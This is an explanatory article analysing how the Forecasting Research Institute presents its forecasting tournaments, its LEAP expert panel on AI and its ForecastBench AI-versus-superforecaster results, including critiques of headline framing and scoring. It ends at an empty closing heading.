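# How the Forecasting Research Institute presents its findings to the public

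## What does the Forecasting Research Institute publish for the public, and where?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a research organisation that collects predictions about large, uncertain questions and studies how accurate they are. Its subjects include artificial intelligence, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded it and is its chief scientist. His earlier research with several collaborators set a standard for measuring the accuracy of forecasts. On the EA Forum, FRI describes its work as the next step, which is to apply that approach to practical decisions with policymakers and nonprofit organisations. Its *About FRI* page also lists panels of experts, new methods for questions that are hard to forecast, and estimates of what particular policies would achieve.

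FRI publishes on its websites, in a Substack newsletter, on X, and on the EA Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken a special interest in threats to human survival.

### The projects and their vocabulary

Most of what FRI tells the public comes from three projects. The oldest is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to a count FRI posted on X in September 2025. A superforecaster is a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Some of the superforecasters FRI now consults earned the label in a competition sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us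 Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The XPT's 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, over periods from a couple of years to the end of the century. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and tried to persuade one another, and FRI paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Its members receive a new set of questions, called a "wave", roughly every month. At the launch FRI counted 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers FRI weights to match the US population. Not everyone answers every wave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a website report on AI in science and medicine, had responses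 from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

FRI usually reports a group's median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. The "median expert" in its posts may therefore be a different person on each question. The median also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. In LEAP's first results, the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 25% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts expected at least 50%, and the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less. Respondents explain their forecasts in written rationales. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of these rationales from the first three waves.

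Many LEAP questions ask for a conditional forecast, a probability on the assumption that something else happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Neither number is an overall estimate. For any one forecaster, that would be an average over the scenarios, each weighted by its own probability:

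P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if slow) × P(slow) + P(catastrophe if moderate) × P(moderate) + P(catastrophe if rapid) × P(rapid)

Somebody who thinks rapid progress very unlikely can give the 10% answer and still worry little about AI.

ForecastBench, which FRI announced in October 2024, tests AI systems instead of asking people about them. The systems give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, so they cannot have memorised the answers, and FRI compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters and the public. Its traditional measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% for an event that does occur scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published in October 2025, reported scores of 0.081 for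 superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI system in the sample. By July 2026, FRI reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters.

### From the forum to the newsletter

On 10 July 2023 FRI released the XPT's results as a 754-page PDF and announced them on the EA Forum in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. By the end of September it had published nine more posts there, according to the forum's archive for FRI. They covered AI risk, AI timelines, nuclear risk, biorisk, results spanning these subjects, and what FRI should do next. The nine posts take about an hour and a half to read, by the forum's estimates. FRI had also planned a post on the expected shape of AI development, but dropped it.

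These were fairly technical pieces for people who already knew the debate. Two of them compared the tournament's forecasts with the inputs to well-known models of when transformative AI might arrive. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* did this input by input for a model from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch put yearly growth in spending at 34% to 91.4%, the superforecasters at 6.4% to 11% and the experts at 5.7% to 19.5%. The "experts" in this post included specialists from other fields and general researchers of existential risk, whereas the July announcement had given its headline risk figures for "domain experts", people forecasting on their own subject.

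FRI posted on the forum only three times in 2024 and four times in 2025. Up to September 2025 these posts linked to its website or to a paper. From October 2025 they linked to Substack, which had become the place where FRI explained its results to general readers. The newsletter directory Reletter's *Forecasting Research Institute* entry counted 14 issues in the spring of 2026. The main posts are these:

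- September 2025: *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, on the first XPT questions with known answers.
- 8 October 2025: *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an update on ForecastBench.
- 10 November 2025: *Introducing LEAP*, with results from the first three waves.
- Around the turn of the year: *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, on Wave 4, whose survey closed on 20 December 2025.
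- 23 February 2026: *What Do Experts and Superforecasters Think about the Geopolitical Implications of AI?*, on Wave 5. It drew a rebuttal from a forecasting company, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.
- March 2026: *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, which introduced the Brier Index. This is a rescaling of the Brier score to run from 0 to 100%, and it leaves the rankings as they were, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes.
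- Spring 2026: *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, and then *When Will Robots Pass the "Coffee Test"?*, on robotics.
- 2 June 2026: *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, on Wave 8.
- Early summer 2026: *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on Wave 9.
- July 2026: *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, took up the following month.
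- Summer 2026: *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on Wave 10, whose survey closed on 7 July.

The LEAP posts soon took on a standard format. Each has a handful of numbered "insights", with a forecast in the heading, a few paragraphs of figures, often some lines on the rationales, and a link to the full report. The LEAP website has the rest, including the wording of the questions and the analysis of the rationales. A careful reader will sometimes need the website, because the posts leave out details such as how many people answered in Waves 9 and 10.

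FRI summarizes its findings even more briefly on X. In a typical thread, it announces a study and then describes each result in one post. In July 2025, one post reported that recent AI capabilities could raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic two to five times, according to 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. The tone is also more promotional than in the newsletter. FRI introduced LEAP on X as "the most rigorous ongoing source of expert forecasts on the future of AI".

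### The first headline numbers

The takeaways in FRI's 2023 forum announcement began with the experts' forecasts. The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. FRI's post on X the same day began with the superforecasters' 1% and left out catastrophe, which gives a less alarming first impression. The forum takeaways did not define catastrophe. In LEAP's later survey on major risks, FRI uses the word for an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years.

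The other takeaways got less prominence. One was that hardly anybody changed their mind, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. So the two groups still disagreed, at 6% and 1%, after months of contact.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The full report includes this caveat, but the announcement's takeaways do not, and it reached the forum page when a reader quoted it in the comments. Experts from a movement that worries about extinction may well give high estimates of it, though the effect need not be the same for every risk. The same reader was puzzled by the experts' estimate of 0.55% for extinction through nuclear war, which was more than five times what Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in the movement, had guessed for nuclear existential risk over roughly the same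 period.

Another commenter pointed to the dropout rates, 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The commenter argued that experts who will spend many hours debating the end of the world with strangers are unusual, and probably more open than most to unorthodox ideas. The report warned that its volunteers could not be treated as representative of their fields. The commenter expected most people to forget this warning, which is more likely when a summary leaves it out.

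In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that asking for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of as a percentage made the answers about a million times smaller, enough to turn 1% into one in 100 million. The commenter who pointed this out suspected anchoring, the tendency of answers to drift towards numbers the question brings to mind. A percentage scale suggests something between 1 and 99, while odds remind people of lotteries. The commenter also asked whether the same effect might partly explain the experts' figures.

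An FRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it would be weaker in the tournament itself, because most experts came with considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but as the commenter pointed out, an effect a thousand times weaker than a factor of a million would still change the estimates a thousandfold. A third participant thought the examples of very rare events, rather than the odds format, might have lowered the answers. The proposed test would give one group rare events as percentages and another group everyday events as odds. Without such a test on experts, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' 2023 estimates is more reliable than the level of either, because both groups answered the same questions in the same format.

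### What the follow-up put first

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had answers. FRI discussed them in a Substack post that September, beginning with AI. In the heading of that section, FRI wrote that respondents, "especially superforecasters", had underestimated AI progress. It cited four results as evidence. Three were on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance by AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

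| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were badly surprised, the superforecasters more so, but these are only four of the 38 questions. Across all 38, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The scores were close partly because the experts made larger errors on climate technology, which both groups expected to advance further than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had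 expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Further down, the post reports that individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not beat the trend rule either. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the experts' better results on AI are no reason to prefer their 6% estimate for extinction to the superforecasters' 1%. The two groups' equal overall scores don't settle which estimate is better either.

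FRI's EA Forum post about the same report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reversed the order used on Substack and began its findings with "overall performance parity between superforecasters and domain experts". Both openings are accurate, but a reader who stopped after the first finding would conclude from the Substack post that superforecasters had done worse, and from the forum post that the groups had tied. A few months later, FRI repeated the AI result in its Wave 4 post as further evidence that experts underestimate benchmark progress, without mentioning the finding of equal accuracy. That was reasonable for a post about AI benchmarks, but repeating one finding without the other can make it the part of the study people remember.

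### Requests for something shorter

Readers have asked FRI for easier formats from the start. In a comment on the 2023 announcement, one asked for a web version of the report because a 754-page PDF was "possibly not the best format". The posts that followed, and later the LEAP website, partly met this request. In November 2025, a reader of the LEAP launch post asked FRI to also publish "snack-sized" findings, like the University of Chicago's Booth surveys of economists, which present two or three questions at a time with a few of the experts' comments in full and take less than five minutes to read. Connacher Murphy, the LEAP paper's first author, replied that FRI had received similar feedback and had the idea on its list. The same reader valued the summaries of rationales more than the numbers, doubting that experts are calibrated well enough for their timelines to be informative. They suggested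 ending each survey with an optional question where experts could add anything else.

LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers interested in AI risk, automatically rejected a submission of the launch text after a detection service rated it more than 50% likely to be the work of a language model. The site applies this filter to new users, whose first post it treats much like an application to join. The flag does not show that an AI wrote the text, since detectors make mistakes, and the rejection notice includes instructions for people who wrote their own posts to request another review. The rejected copy still contains the original claim that experts saw "a 23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030, which FRI reworded on the EA Forum after readers objected that the survey had asked something else.

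## How do the survey posts turn forecasts into headlines, and do the headlines hold?

A LEAP post contains a small part of what FRI collected. In Wave 2, for example, FRI asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematical problems, six of which were still open at the time. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, includes only the forecasts for 2040. The median expert gave 60%, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The LEAP website adds the median forecasts for 2027 (10%) and 2030 (20%), and sorts the experts' reasons into seven lines of argument.

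The first insight in the Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 10 post follows the usual format. In the heading, FRI reports that experts expect 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Below that, FRI gives the 2023 total of about 2.5 million for comparison, and notes that superforecasters and the public show the same pattern with smaller gaps. It then summarizes the forecasters' rationales. Many doubted that AI-discovered treatments would matter much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high. This heading includes the condition that the forecast depends on, the speed of AI progress. Other headings leave out such a condition, or describe a different event from the one FRI asked about.

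### The median expert and the heads of AI companies

In the launch post's third insight, FRI contrasted its panel with the heads of the leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Elon Musk of xAI was nearly certain that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. FRI compared these claims with the panel's forecasts on general AI progress, white-collar jobs and the Millennium Prize Problems.

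Murphy and colleagues made the same comparison in the LEAP paper, but warned that they "cannot directly compare these claims" to LEAP's questions. FRI left this warning out of the launch post. The warning matters most for jobs, where the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. FRI measured white-collar employment using six occupations, including lawyers and software developers, and did not ask how much of the change AI would cause. It then contrasted the forecast with Amodei's "prediction" of 10–20% unemployment, although a few lines earlier it had reported him as saying only that AI could cause unemployment that high.

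FRI also wrote that lab leaders expect human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. But the post quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as expecting AGI in "maybe" five to ten years. He said this in August 2025, so his range starts in 2030, after FRI's ends.

These faults are minor, because people who expect slightly more white-collar jobs in 2030 clearly don't share Musk's view that AI and robots will have replaced all such jobs by then. The comparison on general AI progress had a more serious fault, because it relied on a number that FRI had misdescribed.

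### The 23% figure

FRI originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms every freelance software engineer. But FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid", rather than "moderate" or "slow", as the best match when FRI surveys them at the end of 2030, not how likely the rapid scenario was.

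The EA Forum writer titotal explained why the difference matters. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks the panel is fallible, with a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid and a 20% chance of choosing it if progress is not. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

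So an expert who believes 23% should answer 36%. If the panel is instead wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the expert should answer 28%.

This calculation treats the panel as giving one collective answer, whereas FRI asked for a share of panelists. In a panel of 57 people, the size titotal used, the same percentages mean that about 51 members will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and about 11 if it is not. (titotal's head counts differ slightly, but don't quite follow from the percentages.) The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is about 20.6 people, or 36% of the panel. The likelier outcome is 11 people, or 20%. The best answer depends on the scoring rule, since 36% minimizes the expected squared error and 20% minimizes the expected absolute error. According to titotal, FRI scores this question by squared error.

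The calculation also works in reverse. If every expert had reasoned this way, with the same assumptions about the panel, an average answer of 23% would imply an average belief of about 4%. With a panel that errs 10% of the time in either direction, the same answer would imply an average belief of about 16%.

Few respondents are likely to have done any of this in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and FRI did not repeat at the end what it was asking. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted in a forum comment that he had misread it. The question was easy to misread because, after asking for a forecast of other people's choices, FRI told respondents to select the scenario that "you feel best represents your views". Some of the answers are therefore probably personal probabilities and others predicted vote shares, and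 nobody can tell how many are of each kind.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mismatch, also objected to the scenarios themselves in a comment on titotal's post. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%. If the lowest of three options already assumes a lot of progress, it may raise respondents' expectations. Bouchard pointed out that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was mid-2032 for a reliable household robot. However, the Metaculus question was about a more capable robot than those in the slow scenario, which need a consistent environment and occasional human help.

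Murphy, replying on the forum in a personal capacity, argued that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario. Some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy agreed that FRI should have used the words "best matching" when it reported the results, and said some people at FRI found the scenario questions much less compelling than the rest of the survey.

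By 2 December 2025, about three weeks after the launch, FRI had corrected the paper and the forum post. In both, the 23% is now the share of panelists that the average expert expects to pick "rapid" as the closest match. Ezra Karger, the LEAP paper's corresponding author, defended the question's design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts. He gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will choose "rapid" whatever happens, and argued that Bob's prediction of his peers' answers is more useful than his own fixed opinion.

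FRI needs questions it can score, so it has a good reason to ask about the panel, but that doesn't justify asking only about the panel. As titotal replied, someone who answers 50% might think rapid progress has an even chance, or might think the panelists will answer at random. titotal suggested asking for the respondent's own probability and adding a question that can be scored.

Karger also complained that critics had concentrated on one detail, when each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the findings still hold. But the question behind that detail was one of only a few, out of 18, about AI progress in general, and FRI had used the figure twice in the launch post. The corrected sentence is still in the comparison with the company leaders, but it no longer shows how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

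In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, FRI researchers asked respondents directly for their own probabilities of nearly the same three scenarios (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress combined, which leaves 38.6% for slow. In LEAP, the average expert expected 28% of panelists to choose "slow". The different wording may explain part of this gap, as may the different groups of respondents.

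### AGI "by 2050"

In a heading of its Wave 8 post, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that most experts expect AGI this century, with a median date of 2050. FRI had asked experts how likely AGI was to arrive before 2100 and, if it did, in which year. The median expert put the chance of arrival at 80%. The 2050 date is the median answer to the second question, so it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

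Combining the two answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%, which requires 62.5% of the conditional probability (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts put 50% of that probability by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between these points gives 2057 or 2058. This is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. FRI states the condition in the paragraph under the heading but gives no overall date in the text.

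The event was again a vote, since FRI asked when more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. That could happen before or after AGI arrives. The post also gives two definitions of AGI. In the main text, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a footnote, it must meet the higher standard of beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, with no limit on cost.

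FRI's post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives weak support for its headline about timelines. The question FRI repeated from Wave 1 was about AI's effect on society by 2040, and the post gives no earlier AGI date for comparison. Panelists rated the effect on a scale where 7 is a technology like credit cards and 8 is one like electricity. Among those who answered both times, the averages rose, as FRI reported, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one point and 11% went down by more than one point.

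### A fivefold rise in catastrophic risk

In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute reported "a roughly 5x increase" in the probability of a global AI-related catastrophe if AI progress is rapid rather than slow. These are the median expert's forecasts:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
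| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The heading is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the ratio is much larger, but the risk rises by less than one percentage point, compared with eight points for 2100.

The fivefold figure is also a ratio of two group medians, so it may not match the ratio a typical expert would give. FRI used a better method for another finding in the same post. It calculated AI's share of total catastrophic risk for each respondent and then took the median, which was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

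Faster AI doesn't necessarily explain all of the difference between the two scenarios. Rapid progress might be more likely in a world where governments are racing each other and have relaxed their safety rules, and some of the extra risk would then come from the race and the weak rules. FRI was careful to write in its introduction that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk. The rationales partly support a causal reading, since both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

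The text omits the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, which is probably what readers most want to know. It also gives no figure for moderate progress, so readers can't work out the average themselves. Another heading in the post, that a major AI-driven harm event is "more likely than not by 2050", needs no such averaging because the forecasts behind it are unconditional. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. FRI set the threshold for such an event at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, far below a catastrophe.

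In Wave 10, FRI presented the benefits as a counterpoint to these risks and again used slow and rapid scenarios, so readers can compare the extra eight points of AI risk by 2100 with an extra ten years of US life expectancy in the same year (95 instead of 85). The comparisons in the post's introduction are less consistent. The "10-year jump in life expectancy" is the difference between rapid and slow progress, but the "doubling of GDP growth" in advanced economies is relative to the past two decades.

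### Forecasts overtaken by events

AI has sometimes reached a forecast level before the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the forecast, and FRI has been open about this. The first insight in its Wave 4 post was that AI had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert had predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader commented that this meant five problems out of 15. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three. AI's overall ability had therefore improved less than the scores suggested, although the experts' forecast for 2030 was still five years too slow.

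During the Wave 8 survey, AI nearly reached the level that experts and superforecasters predicted for the end of the year. FRI asked how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human, AI could complete 80% of the time. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and it stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. FRI described this as within the range of the expert and superforecaster predictions. It was slightly below both medians, but AI had more than seven months left to close the gap.

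The Millennium Prize forecasts are harder to judge. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd (2026) reports the result in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and calls his own forecast of 7% by the end of 2027 "woefully off". The launch post's 60% by 2040 still looks reasonable, but the 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030 on the LEAP website look much too low. Over 1,000 AI researchers were even more cautious in a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, giving a median date of about 2054 for a result of this kind.

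FRI's rules could still give the 10% forecast a good score. The question resolves "yes" only on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI found a solution, or that the human solvers testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Todd writes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and in the one completed case the wait was more than seven years. Some forecasters gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because of these delays. If FRI waits for the award, the 2027 question will resolve "no", and a forecast of 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If FRI accepts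 an earlier statement from the institute, the same forecast could score 0.81.

AI's progress in mathematics is also relevant to Bouchard's objection. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems". Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, so the slow scenario was too pessimistic in at least that field.

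### Who came closest?

Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months.

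The median expert in LEAP expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. AI reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025, even higher than the score FRI reported. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July.

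This result depends partly on Todd's choice of measures. Most of them are benchmarks and revenue, where growth has been fastest, and he allows the company leaders to be late by a factor of three. He also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, and that most forecasters expected this. Of the two groups the launch post contrasts, the company leaders have so far been closer than the median expert on what AI can do, but the median expert has been closer on jobs, though Amodei predicted that unemployment would rise within one to five years, a period that runs until 2030.

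## How has FRI reported the contest between AI and superforecasters?

Good Judgment is the main critic of FRI's posts about ForecastBench, FRI's test of AI forecasters. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, businesses and nonprofits, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but readers can check most of its objections against FRI's own publications.

### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

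*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark and found superforecasters clearly ahead of the best AI system. Every two weeks, entrants receive 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are "market questions", such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from four forecasting platforms. On the main ("tournament") leaderboard, entrants also see the platform's forecast for each market question, usually from ten days before the deadline. This forecast is called the "market price" because people on some platforms bet on the outcome.

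The superforecasters took part only once. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's data, 39 of them made forecasts on 21 July 2024. Recent AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so comparing raw Brier scores would favour whichever group had the easier questions.

FRI therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gives 60% to an event, a forecaster gives 70%, and the event happens. The market scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the forecaster (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, so the adjusted score is −0.07. A negative number means the forecaster did better than the market. On the 57 market questions from their round that now have answers, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

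For dataset questions, which have no market price, FRI uses a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. It then weights the market and dataset halves equally, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

### A date for parity

In its October 2025 post, the Forecasting Research Institute presented the results as evidence in a disagreement between Nate Silver, who expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and Tyler Cowen, who expected it in one or two. Superforecasters still led GPT-4.5 by 0.02 Brier points, but the best AI score was improving by about 0.016 a year. FRI projected from this trend that AI would reach parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028, and concluded that Cowen was closer. The public's median forecast had dropped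 from second place to 22nd.

FRI also gave separate dates for the two halves of the benchmark, June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. Both come before the overall date, probably because a different AI system led each half (OpenAI's o3 on dataset questions, GPT-4.5 on market questions), while overall parity requires one system that is good at both.

FRI explained in the same post that GPT-4.5 led on market questions mostly by copying the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact market price. FRI wrote that the "real story" on market questions was on its separate baseline leaderboard, where models get neither market prices nor tools.

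A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's EA Forum version objected that the comparison was unfair to AI, because FRI set a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. Outside teams soon reduced this advantage by combining several AI forecasts. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that systems from xAI and a company called Cassi had tied for second place, ahead of all the models FRI ran itself. xAI had its Grok model search the web, make eight forecasts and average them. Cassi combined forecasts from several models and, when the result was far from the market price, had another model reconsider it. That last step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, but Cassi still trailed the superforecasters by 0.017.

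| FRI post | Superforecasters' lead (Brier points) | FRI's parity date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.020 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| January 2026 | 0.017 | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 |
| March 2026 | 0.017 | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 |

### "Bullish" superforecasters

In February 2026, FRI published LEAP's Wave 5, which included a question about when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. FRI wrote on Substack that superforecasters were "the most bullish group".

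Good Judgment objected that the Substack summary left out a passage from the full report, in which FRI said many forecasters thought AI was good at data-rich questions but struggled with geopolitical judgment. Others thought that the old human baseline, the many data-heavy questions and the repeated attempts by AI systems could make AI look better than it is. One respondent wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

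The complaint is partly right. FRI did tell Substack readers that "the significance of that achievement is debated", as Good Judgment itself quotes, but it didn't tell them why. "Bullish" is a fair description of the dates, since superforecasters gave the earliest one, but it is misleading about their opinion of AI, because some of them expected an early win for reasons that have little to do with forecasting skill. One superforecaster expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard".

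### The Brier Index

In March, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, tried to solve a different communication problem. Few readers can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good, or whether a gap of 0.017 is large. The score is in squared units, and lower is better, which decision-makers often find confusing. The Brier Index takes the square root and reverses the scale:

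Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100%, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 50%. Superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. These scores are not percentages of correct answers. A forecaster who gives a 51% probability to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't favors the correct outcome every time but scores 51%.

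The new scale also moved the projected parity date from March to May 2027, although nobody's forecasts had changed. The date moved because FRI fits a straight line to the scores, and a straight line in Brier scores becomes a curve in the index. FRI explained this in the post and added that its interval covers only uncertainty about where the line lies, not the possibility that progress speeds up.

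FRI originally claimed that the index, like the Brier score, rewards people for reporting their true beliefs. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out that it doesn't. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If you believe an event is 70% likely, answering 70% gives an expected difference of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while answering 100% gives only 0.30, so you can expect a better score if you exaggerate. FRI withdrew the claim, thanked both readers and showed that the incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears with as few as ten independent questions. The rankings were unaffected because FRI averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index.

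### "Likely reached parity"

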